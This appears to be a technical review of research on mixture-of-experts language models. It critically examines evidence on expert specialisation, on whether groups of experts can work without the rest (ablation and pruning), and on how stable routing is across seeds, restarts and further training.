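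Experts with similar router vectors can still receive different tokens. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding (2, 2) to both gives (3, 2) and (2, 3), which have a similarity of 0.92, but the difference between the two experts' scores is unchanged for every token. Ahrac and colleagues therefore show that the penalty changes the router's geometry, but not that it weakens specialisation. Comparing how the two models route code, prose and mathematics would test whether it does.

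### Dense starts, expert size and router type

Developers can also start from a trained dense model and copy its feed-forward block into every expert. Wang and colleagues, like *OLMoE*, suggest that this explains why Mixtral's experts show so little specialisation. This is plausible because, if all experts are identical and the routing weights add up to one, the layer's output is the same whichever experts run. At first, then, the prediction loss does not train the router to prefer one expert to another. The experts begin to differ only because the initial routing sends them different tokens.

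This is an inference about one model, and the large size of Mixtral's experts could also be the reason. Training the same architecture twice, once from a copy of a dense model and once from random weights, with the same data and balancing, would show how much the initialisation matters.

The evidence on the number and size of experts has a similar weakness. Herbst and colleagues linked sparser routing to more interpretable neurons, but the MoEs they compared also differ in many other ways.

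Changing the form of the router made little difference to specialisation in a small controlled experiment. In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) compared an ordinary linear router with one that uses only the angle between the hidden state and each router vector. Over three seeds, the score for how coherent an expert's tokens are was 0.250 with the linear router and 0.232 with the angle-based one. The scores for how distinct the experts are were almost equal, at 0.361 and 0.362. The experiment held the training recipe fixed, so it does not test their conclusion that the recipe drives specialisation.

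### Training the router to separate domains

Load balancing leaves open how the router divides the experts. Suppose a layer has two experts, k = 1, and equal amounts of code and prose. The load is even if each expert receives half of the code and half of the prose, and equally even if one receives all the code and the other all the prose. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, add a training objective that favours the second arrangement:

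1. For each text in a batch, average the router's probabilities over all tokens.
2. Average the results over all texts with the same domain label.
3. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each pair of domains.
4. Add a penalty that grows as these divergences shrink.

They trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese and mathematical text. One version used those three categories as labels, while the other used 49 labels, with 24 topics in each language and one label for mathematics. The table gives the average score on seven benchmarks.

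| Total parameters | No divergence objective | 3 labels | 49 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 34.13 | 33.98 | 34.91 |
| 8 billion | 35.10 | 35.54 | 35.77 |
| 15 billion | 35.59 | 36.34 | 36.65 |

Li and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across sizes, but the smallest model did slightly worse with three labels. The gains with 49 labels are more regular, though small. Half of the 15-billion-parameter model's gain comes from one benchmark, ARC-Challenge, where its score rose from 29.83 to 33.56 per cent. All the reported scores on that benchmark are consistent with a set of 295 questions, so the rise amounts to 11 more correct answers. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs with other seeds. Their finding that the objective also lowered the language-modelling loss depends less on a few questions.

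The objective directly rewards separation in the routing, so greater separation is expected. A stronger test is whether the experts became less interchangeable. Li and colleagues tested this in the largest model by randomly reassigning the router's vectors to experts, one layer at a time, so that tokens went to the wrong experts. Perplexity mostly rose more in the models trained with the objective, especially in layer 4 of the version with 49 labels. The experts therefore seem to differ more in function. But the test doesn't show that they differ by topic, because experts for different kinds of punctuation would also be hard to interchange.

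Pushing the weights apart has been less successful. *Geometric Regularization in MoEs* (2026) tested a penalty meant to make weights orthogonal (at right angles to one another). Over five seeds, perplexity was 5.94 without the penalty and 6.00 with it, a difference well within the variation between runs. The overlap between weights was only about 0.0005 to begin with, and the overlap between activations barely changed from 0.57. Li and colleagues' objective acts on the routing of real text instead, although it still lets every token choose from all the experts. A stricter approach limits all tokens in a document to one pool of experts, to make that pool usable without the others.

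## Can a group of experts do its job without the rest?

A group of experts that works without the others would be a module in the strict sense, but routing counts can't show whether a group can do this. In one layer, 90 per cent of the routing assignments for legal text might go to the same 32 experts, and the model could still fail on law with only those 32 because it may need the experts that receive the other 10 per cent. The table compares the interventions researchers use instead.

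| Intervention | What it can show | Why the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off one expert | Whether the model needs that expert | After a small loss, other experts may be standing in for it. After a large one, it may serve every subject. |
| Keep one group and remove the rest | Whether the group is enough | The model may have so many spare experts that other groups would do as well. |
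| Keep all experts but change the routing | Whether other experts would have done as well or better | The result depends on which alternatives the researcher tries. |

If two experts that close brackets in formulas produce nearly the same output, removing one may reduce the model's performance only slightly, while removing both may reduce it a lot. Removing an expert that processes commas and articles in every kind of text might also reduce performance a lot, even though that expert doesn't specialise in any subject.

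Researchers also switch experts off in different ways. In the toy layer introduced at the beginning, setting expert 1's output to zero leaves only expert 2's contribution, (−0.38, 0.76). If the router is instead blocked from choosing expert 1, expert 4 runs in its place, with routing weights of 0.73 for expert 2 and 0.27 for expert 4. Because only the second method replaces the missing expert, the drops in performance measured with the two methods are not directly comparable.

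### The cost of losing one expert

*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* treats the increase in loss when an expert is removed as a measure of how specialised that expert is. The paper compares small models trained on 1.6 billion different tokens with models trained 32 times over on a thirty-second of that amount. After training, the researchers set one expert's output to zero at a time and recorded the increase in loss on 16,384 tokens of web text. Repetition multiplied the median increase by 1.1 in models with 16 experts per layer and by 2.3 in models with 128. Dropout, which randomly zeroes parts of the network during training, made the median increase smaller.

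The test text all came from the web, so these results can't show whether an expert has a narrow role or matters everywhere. Repeating the training data also made the models much worse. With 64 experts, the loss on held-out web text was 6.05 with repeated data and 4.61 without. A model that has memorised its training data may make confident wrong predictions on new text, which could make its loss more sensitive to any change, whether or not its experts are more specialised.

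The paper also describes experts as more specialised in models with fewer of them, because removing one reduces performance more. But these models use four experts per token, so at an even load each expert runs for a quarter of tokens if there are 16 and for about 3 per cent if there are 128. Removing one of the 16 therefore affects eight times as many tokens. Dividing the drop in performance by the expert's share of tokens would correct for this.

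*What Gets Activated* distinguishes "domain experts", which run often in a domain, from "driver experts", which strongly influence the model's predictions. It identifies domain experts with the score (1 − H) × A, where A is the share of the domain's inputs on which the expert runs and H measures uncertainty in its routing weight. It identifies driver experts by changing the router's score for an expert by one unit and measuring how far the predicted probabilities shift. In the toy layer, raising expert 2's router score by one would lift its routing weight from 0.38 to 0.62.

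They then multiplied the router's scores for each group by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8. The table gives the percentage of school mathematics problems that each model solved.

| Change to the router's scores | Mixtral | DeepSeekMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | 84.6 | 81.2 |
| Lower for domain experts | 78.1 | 81.3 | 80.4 |
| Lower for driver experts | 75.2 | 75.8 | 75.0 |
| Higher for domain experts | 82.1 | 86.8 | 81.6 |
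| Higher for driver experts | 82.1 | 86.8 | 81.6 |

Lowering the driver experts' scores did more harm than lowering the domain experts' scores. The same was true in a test of recognising emotions in dialogue, while on MMLU neither change reduced accuracy by more than about 2 points. The last two rows are identical in all three models. If the two groups contained the same experts, the rows for lowered scores should also match, but they differ by up to 5.5 points, so one of the identical rows is probably a copying error.

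These results show that some experts influence the answers more than others, but not that the influence is specific to mathematics. The score for domain experts uses one domain at a time, so an expert that runs often on everything can qualify in all three domains. The paper reports no comparison with random or equally active experts, and it doesn't test whether lowering the scores of the mathematics experts harms other tasks less than it harms mathematics. The tokens it links to driver experts include general words such as "what" and "because", which would fit a general role.

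### Would other experts have done better?

*When Are Experts Misrouted?* changes the routing and leaves every expert in place. The researchers took mathematics solutions that the models had written themselves and kept only correct ones. For each token, they changed the routing in one layer:

1. Take the 32 experts with the highest router scores.
2. Add random noise to the scores and pick the k highest. Repeat this to get 32 alternative sets, each the same size as the router's own.
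3. Run the rest of the model with each set and record the probability of the token that actually came next.
4. Group the tokens by their average probability under the alternative sets.

The table gives the results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The chance column gives the values expected if the router's set were equally likely to rank anywhere among the 33.

| | Average above 90% | Average 50–90% | Average up to 50% | Chance |
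|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% | |
| Router's set is the best | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| Router's set is in the best five | 68.8% | 9.6% | 10.5% | 15.2% |
| Router's set is in the best ten | 80.5% | 26.5% | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| Probability with the router's set | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% | |
| Probability with the best set | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% | |

The choice among these sets hardly matters for most tokens. The paper calls the router "uninformative" for the uncertain tokens in the third column, and the ranks support this. But the 20-point gap between the router's set and the best one exaggerates the router's failure, because the researchers picked the best of 33 sets after seeing the next token. That set would beat the router's even if the sets differed only by luck.

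The router's set also ranks first less often than it would by chance, but ranks in the top ten slightly more often. This is expected of a set near the middle of the range, with the noisy alternatives scattered on both sides. The router's choice on uncertain tokens is therefore about average, not especially bad. The pattern is weaker in OLMoE, where the router's set ranked first for 6.4 per cent of uncertain tokens and 23.9 per cent of tokens in the middle group.

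The researchers then retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001 per cent of the parameters, to prefer sets of experts that had predicted better. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS-20B solved slightly more competition problems afterwards. The paper presents this as a check that the router can learn to choose better routes, not as a useful improvement.

A group of experts picked by routing counts might fail without the rest even if a better group exists, so the results of modularity tests depend on how researchers choose the group.

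### Removing and keeping subject experts in DeepSeek models

The best evidence for modularity in models not trained to be modular comes from pruning, which permanently removes experts to save memory. *Not All Experts are Equal* (2024) found that pruned models kept more of their mathematical ability when the experts to remove were chosen using mathematics problems rather than general web text. *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2025) ran stricter tests on DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 routed experts per layer.

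The researchers listed the 128 experts in each layer that received the most routing weight on mathematics problems, and made similar lists for programming and science. They then removed the experts that were on one subject's list but on neither of the others. The table shows the percentage scores, with each subject's own test in bold.

| Experts removed | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) |
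|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 |
| Mathematics only | **67.3** | 65.3 | 69.2 |
| Programming only | 78.7 | **55.7** | 71.7 |
| Science only | 79.3 | 61.1 | **59.1** |

Each removal lowered the score in its own subject by 8 to 12 points and changed the other scores by less than 2.5 points. The mathematics test has only 30 problems, so its figures are imprecise, but the pattern holds in all three subjects. These results are much stronger evidence than a high selection rate, because they show that the model depends on each group of experts more for one subject than for the others.

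Part of the contrast comes from how these experts were selected, since they received less routing weight in the other two subjects. The test also doesn't show that subject experts matter more to their subject than general ones do. That would require removing equally active experts that are on all three lists.

The same researchers ran the opposite test, keeping one group of experts and removing the rest. They scored each expert on 25 examples from a subject, including the model's own answers. For each token, the score multiplies the expert's routing weight, the length of its output vector, and how much the routed experts together change the direction of the token's hidden state. The table gives DeepSeek-R1's average over eight tests in mathematics, programming, science, medicine, finance and computer operation. The full model scores 67.2.

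| How they chose the experts | 128 of 256 kept | 64 of 256 kept |
|---|---|---|
| By the score, separately for each domain | 66.6 | 45.2 |
| By total routing weight, separately for each domain | 56.5 | 8.8 |
| By frequency of use, separately for each domain | 31.6 | 2.6 |
| At random | 17.4 | 3.3 |
| By the score, one group for all domains | 61.5 | not in the comparison |

Half of the experts are almost enough to do the job if the researcher picks the right ones, but the most frequently used half is clearly the wrong choice. This agrees with Engmann and colleagues, who found that routing statistics do not predict the effect of an ablation.

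However, the last row shows that most of this success comes from spare capacity rather than from experts dividing the work by subject. A single half of the experts, chosen for all domains together, keeps 91 per cent of the full model's score. Choosing a separate half for each domain adds 5 points, and about half of that gain comes from the finance test.

Keeping only a quarter of the experts is a harder test, and the results vary. DeepSeek-R1's score on AIME 2024 fell only from 77.1 to 72.8, but its score on medical exam questions fell from 92.7 to 26.6. DeepSeek-V3-0324 has the same architecture, but its score on the medical questions fell only from 87.5 to 84.6, and its average score fell from 54.1 to 49.2. A quarter of the experts is still 64 per layer, eight times as many as a token uses.

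The groups are fairly consistent within a subject. Dong and colleagues used routing weight to choose 128 experts for each of four sets of competition mathematics problems. Any two of these groups shared more than 84 per cent of their experts, while two random groups of that size would share 50 per cent on average.

### Training groups of experts to work alone

Developers can also assign subjects to experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min describe two methods, BTX and FlexOlmo, that train separate experts on preset domains such as mathematics or code and then merge them into one MoE. These experts can work without the others, but only because the developers assigned their subjects, so they are not evidence that ordinary training divides experts this way. The approach also requires domain labels for the training texts, and its fixed categories make it harder to adapt the model to a new domain.

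Wang and colleagues designed EMO to develop such groups without labels. They assume that the tokens of one document usually belong to one domain, and they make each document use a limited pool of experts during training:

1. Average the router's probabilities over all tokens in the document.
2. Take the d experts with the highest averages as the document's pool.
3. Set the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescale the rest to add up to one.
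4. Let each token choose its experts from the pool. One further expert is shared and runs for every token.

The pool size d is random for each document, from 8 to all 127 routed experts, so an average pool contains about half of them. In shorter trial runs, Wang and colleagues fixed it at 32. That model scored 36.6 per cent on MMLU with 32 experts per layer, 33.6 with all 128 and 29.6 with 8. Random pool sizes raised these scores to 37.0, 38.1 and 33.7 respectively, so the model learned to work with groups of different sizes.

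EMO also needs load balancing over a whole batch, as in Qiu and colleagues' models. Balancing over only a few documents conflicts with the limit on each document's pool of experts and made training unstable.

EMO has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more in a final phase, and trained a standard MoE with the same architecture on the same data. With all experts available, the two models score as follows.

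| Test | Standard MoE | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang and colleagues say that EMO matches the standard model. The difference on GSM8K is about 25 of 1,319 problems and could easily be due to chance. But EMO scored lower on four of the five rows, and on the same four in a shorter pair of runs on 130 billion tokens, so the constraint probably lowers scores slightly.

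### How much survives in a small group

To test the groups, Wang and colleagues divided MMLU into subjects such as physics, history and law. For each subject, they used 40 per cent of the questions to find the experts with the highest average routing probability in each layer. They then removed the other experts and tested the model on the remaining questions. EMO lost about 1 point with a quarter of its experts left and 3 points with an eighth, while the standard MoE lost about 10 and 15 points.

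Guessing would score 25 per cent on MMLU, so the last column of each pair shows how much of the full model's lead over guessing remains. The standard model's scores in the table are approximate.

| Experts kept per layer | EMO's score | EMO's remaining lead | Standard model's score | Standard model's remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 100% | 42.4 | 100% |
| 32 | 41.4 | 92% | about 32 | about 43% |
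| 16 | 39.9 | 84% | about 27 | about 14% |

With an eighth of its experts, the standard model does little better than guessing, so "a loss of 15 points" understates the damage. Losses this large can only come from MMLU, because on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the standard model starts only about 9 points above guessing.

On GSM8K, which has no answer options to guess from, EMO solved 12.0 per cent of the problems with all its experts, 12.2 per cent with 16 per layer and 6.9 per cent with eight per layer.

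The choice of experts matters, because randomly chosen groups in EMO soon did no better than guessing as they got smaller. Wang and colleagues also tried choosing experts with Dong and colleagues' score. This helped the standard model when they kept larger groups, but its performance still fell steeply with smaller ones.

None of this shows directly that a group is specific to its subject. A group chosen for physics might do equally well on history if both subjects relied on the same general experts. Testing each group on the other subjects would settle this, but Wang and colleagues report only an indirect test, using the models from the shorter runs. On MMLU's "other" category, which mixes miscellaneous subjects, EMO's groups did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch, but they matched or beat such models on the remaining subjects. This would be surprising if one small general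 group served every subject.

In a preliminary test, they also trained a 32-expert group further on its own and then returned it to the full model. The full model improved but did not perform as well as the group did alone. The groups are therefore only partly independent of the experts around them.

### Why the standard model fails

The standard model failed, as one would expect if its experts specialise mainly in classes of tokens. Suppose a layer has 128 experts in 16 groups of eight, and each group handles one class, such as punctuation or prepositions. Suppose also that text on every subject uses all 16 classes equally. Keeping 32 experts would preserve only four groups, so three quarters of the tokens in any subject would lose their usual experts. If the same experts were instead in four groups of 32, one per subject, keeping the right group would leave every token in that subject with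 its usual experts.

Wang and colleagues looked for this difference by grouping tokens from 12,000 documents according to their routing. In the standard model, the clusters had labels such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, and each document's tokens were spread across many clusters. In EMO, the clusters had labels such as health or US politics, and most of a document's tokens were in the same cluster. A language model wrote the labels, so they are only rough descriptions.

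EMO's design partly explains its pattern, because training forces the tokens in a document to share a pool of experts. But training doesn't force two documents about health to use the same pool, so the grouping by topic is a real result. Expert use also differed much more between 24 labelled kinds of web page in EMO than in the standard model, especially in later layers.

With eight experts per layer, the standard model answered one school mathematics problem by repeating "2005" many times. With 32, it wrote grammatical sentences but got the arithmetic wrong. Its inability to write sentences with eight experts hints that it had lost experts every subject needs, although Wang and colleagues show only a few examples. The failure is evidence against subject modules, but it doesn't by itself identify what the experts do instead, because random hash routing would also scatter each document over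 all the experts.

DeepSeek-V3-0324 kept most of its ability with a quarter of its experts, so the standard model's steep fall may not be typical of much larger models. DeepSeek has twice as many experts per layer and far more parameters, which may give it more spare capacity. Dong and colleagues also used different tests. Running the same selection method and tests on standard models of several sizes would show whether size explains the difference.

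The experts in a standard model can also become more modular late in training. Wang and colleagues took the standard model after 1 trillion tokens and applied the document pools only during the final 50 billion. The resulting model scored 42.3 on MMLU with all its experts and 38.8 with a quarter of them, a loss of 3.5 points, compared with about 10 for the standard model.

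## Do specialisations survive a new seed, a restart or further training?

An expert that handles Java a tenth of the way through training might still do so at the end but lose that role in fine-tuning. A second training run might produce a Java expert with a different number, or none. Most of the evidence comes from single training runs and restarts. Much less comes from new seeds, which are needed to test the claim that models develop the same modules every time.

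### Within one training run

*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* ran the same 16,384 tokens of web text through checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) 200 steps apart, and counted how many tokens kept the same highest-scoring expert from one checkpoint to the next. In a model with 64 experts per layer, agreement was at the chance level between the start of training and step 200. It was 60 per cent at step 400, a tenth of the way through training, and over 95 per cent at the end. Models of other sizes showed similar patterns. *OpenMoE* also reports that routes settle early.

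Routing can drift slowly even when agreement between neighbouring checkpoints is high. Suppose a random 5 per cent of tokens change their top expert between each pair of checkpoints and never change back. After ten checkpoints, about half of this training run, only 60 per cent of tokens would still have their original top expert. If instead the same few tokens kept switching between two experts, about 95 per cent would. The published figures are consistent with both cases.

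Router saturation avoids the problem by comparing each checkpoint with the finished model. It is the share of the experts chosen at the checkpoint that the finished model also chooses for the same tokens. If a layer picks eight of 64 experts and six of the eight are the same at the end, saturation is 75 per cent, while random choices would give 12.5 per cent. *OLMoE* uses the term in this sense, but Ternovtsii and Bilak use it for how evenly the router spreads its probability over the experts for one token, so their saturation figures don't measure persistence.

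Even a fully saturated router would not prove that the experts' roles are fixed, because an expert can keep receiving the same tokens while learning to process them differently. Late changes to training can also affect how experts work together, as they did when Wang, Bhagia and Min introduced document pools only at the end of a run.

### Further training on new data

Fine-tuning starts from a trained model's weights, so each expert keeps its index and researchers can track it directly. Published studies of language models rarely do this.

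The Hebrew training by Bar Joseph and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. If their counts of language experts referred to individual experts, at least 31 of the 72 in Qwen3 and 33 of the 34 in Nemotron lost their preference. The real losses could be larger, because some of the 41 language experts in Qwen3 after training may have been new.

But the counts come from averages over layers, so they don't show what happened to any single expert. They also depend on a cutoff, so a tiny fall in preference could remove an expert's label. Comparing each expert's lift on Hebrew before and after training, layer by layer, would show which preferences survived. The comparison would need a control model trained for just as long on its original mix of text, since some preferences might change anyway.

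Fine-tuning can also change which tokens an expert receives without changing the expert. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* did this by retraining only a router. A study of fine-tuning therefore has to measure both which tokens an expert receives and what it does with them.

### Restarting a run on different machines

A large training run divides its work over many machines, and the division can change if the run stops and resumes on a different number of them. The same numbers may then be added in a different order, which can change the total because computers round each result to a fixed number of digits. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01.

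Xin tested how much such rounding affects an MoE, using 80 training runs of models with 25 to 117 million parameters. The main model has six layers of 16 experts, uses four experts per token (k = 4) and was trained on 20 million tokens. Each run differed from a reference run in one respect, such as how work was divided between processes (the machine layout), the seed or the order of the data. Some runs changed only one starting weight, by the smallest amount the computer can represent. Repeating a run with the same layout gave identical results to the last bit, so the differences between layouts did not come from random scheduling.

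The table compares the finished models with the reference model on 16,384 new tokens. The second column shows the difference in predicted probabilities as a multiple of the difference that a new seed makes. A routing decision is one token's choice of experts in one layer. The loss barrier is how far the loss rises above the level expected from two models' own losses when their weights are blended in varying proportions.

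| Change | Difference in predictions | Same top prediction | Routing decisions that differ | Loss barrier, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seed | 1.00 | 66.4% | not comparable | 3.54 |
| New data order | 1.46 | 59.0% | 96% | not reported |
| New machine layout | 0.80 | 68.9% | 92% | 0.42 |
| Smallest possible change to one weight | 0.81 | 68.5% | 93% | 0.43 |

The reference model and the eight models with other layouts had similar losses, between 4.58 and 4.61. New seeds gave losses between 4.58 and 4.63. Almost every routing decision had changed, which a developer could not tell from the loss alone.

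The low barrier suggests that models with different layouts still share much of their structure. Unlike models with different seeds, they start from the same weights. The high barrier between seeds could arise even if their experts had the same roles but were numbered differently, so it doesn't show that the roles differ.

### How near-ties start the divergence

The changes begin at near-ties, where the lowest-scoring expert the router chooses and the highest-scoring one it rejects have almost the same score. In the toy layer from the beginning, the router chose expert 2 with a score of 1.5 and rejected expert 4 with a score of 0.5. A rounding error could not reverse that choice, but it could have if expert 4 had scored 1.4999999.

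When a near-tie flips, a different expert processes the token and learns from it. The experts' weights then differ slightly between the two runs, which changes later scores and flips more decisions. After 16 steps, a new layout had changed at most one decision in a thousand. The typical gap between the two scores was 380 to 700 times smaller for the changed decisions than for the unchanged ones. From step 128 on, most decisions differed, including many that had not been close.

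This is strong evidence about where the divergence starts, but it doesn't show that near-ties cause all of it. A direct test would force the second run to copy the reference run's routing for the first hundred steps and check whether the models still drift apart.

A comparison with dense models suggests that the router contributes to the divergence. In high-precision arithmetic, a new layout changed a dense model's predictions only 12% as much as a new seed did. In lower precision, the figure was 58%, compared with 81% for the MoE. Rounding can therefore make dense models diverge too, and developers usually train large models in low precision.

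Near-ties can matter after pretraining too. Xin cites work by Ma and colleagues on reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and learns from how well they score. Developers often use one program to write the answers and another to update the weights. Even with the same weights and text, small numerical differences between the programs changed which experts ran at near-ties, and this could make training collapse. Ma and colleagues solved the problem by having the second program reuse the routing that the first had recorded.

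The effect of a restart depends on when it happens. Xin resumed the reference run with new layouts from two checkpoints.

| Point of the restart | Difference in predictions, relative to a new seed | Routing decisions that differ at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.80 | 92% |
| After 10% of training | about 0.35 | 58–61% |
| After 84% of training | about 0.02 | 15% |

Late restarts leave the models less time to diverge, which only partly explains their stability. Models with different layouts from the start differed more after 64 steps than the late restarts did after almost 200. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was constant by then, so smaller updates can't explain the late stability either. Routing seems to become less sensitive during training, which fits the early settling in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*. But these are small models, and Xin tested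 only two restart points and no restart during fine-tuning.

### How strict the 92 per cent figure is

A routing decision counts as different if any of the chosen experts differs. For example, a token's routing counts as different if it goes to experts 2, 5, 9 and 14 in one run and to 2, 5, 9 and 11 in the other, even though three of the four experts are the same.

There are 1,820 ways to choose four experts out of 16. If both runs chose uniformly at random, they would pick the same set for 0.05 per cent of tokens. They did so for about 8 per cent, roughly 150 times as often. Some experts may be used more than others in both runs, which would raise the chance level, but hardly 150-fold.

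The strict count also affects comparisons between models with different numbers of experts. Xin varied the number of experts while keeping total and active size fixed, and found that more decisions changed when the experts were smaller and more numerous. The last column of the table below shows what would happen if, in all four models, each chosen expert had a 55 per cent chance of staying, independently of the others.

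| Experts and k | Possible sets | Decisions that differed | Expected if each expert stays with 55% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, k = 2 | 28 | 68% | 70% |
| 16, k = 4 | 1,820 | 94% | 91% |
| 32, k = 8 | 10.5 million | 100% | 99% |
| 64, k = 16 | 489 trillion | 100% | 100% |

This simple assumption nearly reproduces the measured figures. Xin concludes that finer experts make routing much less reproducible, but the increase from 68 to 100 per cent could arise just because more experts have to match. The router chooses a quarter of the experts in each of these models, so a given expert would stay by chance about 25 per cent of the time, well below 55 per cent. However, near-ties become more common with more experts, rising from 2.7 to 23.3 per cent of decisions early in training. Reporting the average number of shared experts would show whether individual assignments also become less stable.

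The same calculation makes the effect of the restarts look less drastic. With k = 4, each expert could still have an 80 per cent chance of staying selected if 60 per cent of decisions differ, and a 96 per cent chance if 15 per cent differ.

These figures don't show whether the experts kept their roles. An expert that mostly receives punctuation could lose half its tokens and gain other punctuation in their place. Two experts could also swap roles early in training, and all their tokens would then appear to change experts even though the division of labour was the same. Xin did not compare the kinds of tokens each expert received in different runs. That would require labelled text and, to detect swaps, a way of matching experts between runs.

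Many experts seem able to replace one another, judging by the outputs. Predictions changed 0.80 to 0.85 times as much as they did with a new seed, whether the model had 8 experts or 64. Xin suggests that a token sent to a different small expert still gets a similar result, which would fit the redundancy that Engmann and colleagues found in released models.

### Matching the experts of two models

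Experts in models trained from different seeds must be matched before they are compared, because their numbering is arbitrary. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2025) analyses which changes to an MoE layer leave its output the same. Two such changes are reordering the experts together with their router vectors, and adding the same vector to every router vector, which raises all the scores for a token equally. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the routers of two layers that compute the same function can differ only in these two ways. With sparse routing, matching experts have to agree only on the inputs for which they run, so they should be compared on tokens that they actually receive.

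To match experts, a researcher first scores how similar each expert in model A is to each expert in model B, for example by how often the two run on the same tokens. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The next table shows why taking the best pair first can give a lower total.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
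| A3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Pairing A1 with B1 uses the highest score but leaves A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.5. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.9. With 64 experts there are about 10⁸⁹ possible pairings, and the algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

Choosing the best pairing also makes unrelated models look alike. Suppose the similarities between two sets of 64 experts were independent random numbers between 0 and 1. A random pair would score 0.5 on average, but the best pairing would average about 0.97. Real similarity scores are less evenly spread and not independent, so the effect will usually be smaller. The right baseline is still always the best pairing of unrelated experts, not the average pair. Using separate documents for pairing and measuring also helps, as it does when picking single experts.

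Tran and colleagues studied whether independently trained MoEs are linearly connected, meaning that the loss barrier between them is close to zero. They report finding such connections after matching the experts, in several kinds of MoE and on datasets of different sizes and types. Once the experts in these models are in the right order, blending each one with its partner gives a model that still works.

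However, a low barrier does not prove that the partners have the same role. If a layer has many spare experts, blending could ruin some of them with little effect on the loss. To show that the matching matters, researchers also need to measure the barrier for random pairings. They can show that partners have the same role only by comparing the tokens they receive and their outputs on those tokens.

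### Similar quality and similar averages

Models can perform equally well with quite different routing. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, trained small models with 1,024 single-neuron experts per layer. They compared five versions of a router that uses the angle between vectors. One version picks 12 experts at once, while another picks four at a time in three rounds, updating the hidden state between rounds. With three seeds for each version, all 15 runs had a perplexity between 33.9 and 34.7. A single run with a frozen random router reached 35.0, one with hash routing reached 36.0, and an ordinary linear router reached 32.8.

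Equal perplexity is no evidence that two runs have developed the same experts. If many ways of dividing the tokens work almost equally well, the prediction loss does little to push every run towards the same division. Similar roles could still recur across runs, since the text is the same and other features of training might favour them.

Ternovtsii and Bilak's comparison of linear and angle-based routers found averages that were stable across three seeds, but these averages don't show whether individual experts kept the same roles. The normalised mutual information between tokens and experts was 0.512 ± 0.006 with the linear router and 0.515 ± 0.006 with the angle-based one. The divergence between experts' token distributions also varied little, at 0.805 ± 0.004 and 0.808 ± 0.001 respectively.

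So the amount of specialisation barely varied between seeds, but the categories could have been different each time. One of their models had an expert for "tropical", "Hurricane", "storm" and "cyclone". A second seed might have an expert for tennis instead, with the same effect on the average. Similarly, hash routing with a new random hash for each seed would give almost the same mutual information every time, even though different tokens would share an expert in each model.

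They also found that scores for the coherence of each expert's tokens varied less between seeds with the angle-based router, and interpreted this as more stable specialisation patterns. This is evidence that the scores are more stable, but showing that the patterns are stable would require comparing the experts across seeds. The 60 per cent overlap that Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found is not evidence of stable patterns either, because it was within single MoEs.

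### Comparing experts from different seeds

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* also directly compares experts from models trained with two different seeds. Ternovtsii and Bilak listed the 20 words that each expert's output promotes most, then searched the other model for the expert with the most similar list. The average Jaccard index of these best matches was 0.15 for the models that use 12 experts at once and 0.13 for those that use four, or about five shared words out of 20.

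They report an overlap about 500 times higher than a random baseline of 0.0003. But that baseline is the expected index for one pair of random lists from a vocabulary of 32,000 words, while the measured overlap is the best of 1,024 comparisons. Among 1,024 random lists, at least one would almost always share a word with the expert's list, and the best match would average about 0.03. The measured overlap is therefore about five times the chance level.

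Even 0.03 may be too low, because the baseline treats every word as equally likely to be on any list. Trained models represent related words in similar ways, so random directions in both models' hidden states might promote several month names together. Repeating the search with random directions in place of the experts would show how much of the overlap comes from the vocabulary rather than the experts.

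The average also doesn't show how many experts recur. All of them might have a loose counterpart with five words in common, or about 12 per cent might return with exactly the same words while the rest match only at the chance level of 0.03. Both cases would give an average of about 0.15, but in the second a few roles would be highly stable. Publishing the distribution of best matches would distinguish the two.

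Ternovtsii and Bilak also compared the output weights and found no similarity beyond chance. The best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.107, against about 0.116 for random vectors. They conclude that the two models implement overlapping functions with entirely different weights. But the positions in a hidden state have no fixed meaning, so one model might represent months mainly in entry 40 and the other in entry 700. Two experts could therefore do the same thing and still have unrelated weights. The result confirms that raw weights are not comparable between seeds, but it doesn't show how similar the experts' computations are.

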